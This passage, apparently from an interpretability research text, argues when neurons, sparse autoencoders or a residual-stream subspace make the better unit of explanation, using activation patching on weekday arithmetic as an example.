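Neurons are a direct alternative to SAEs and other learned dictionaries of MLP activations. If the neurons already give equally short and accurate explanations, the dictionary adds only its own errors and instability. In the residual stream, a subspace has to be compared with the components that write to it. On weekday arithmetic, for example, one could patch the plane of days, then patch only the most important neurons and attention heads that write to it. If a few components reproduced the whole effect and their separate roles explained the answers, the plane would be a convenient summary. If the effect needed hundreds of components but depended only on where their combined output fell in the plane, the plane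 would be the better unit of explanation.
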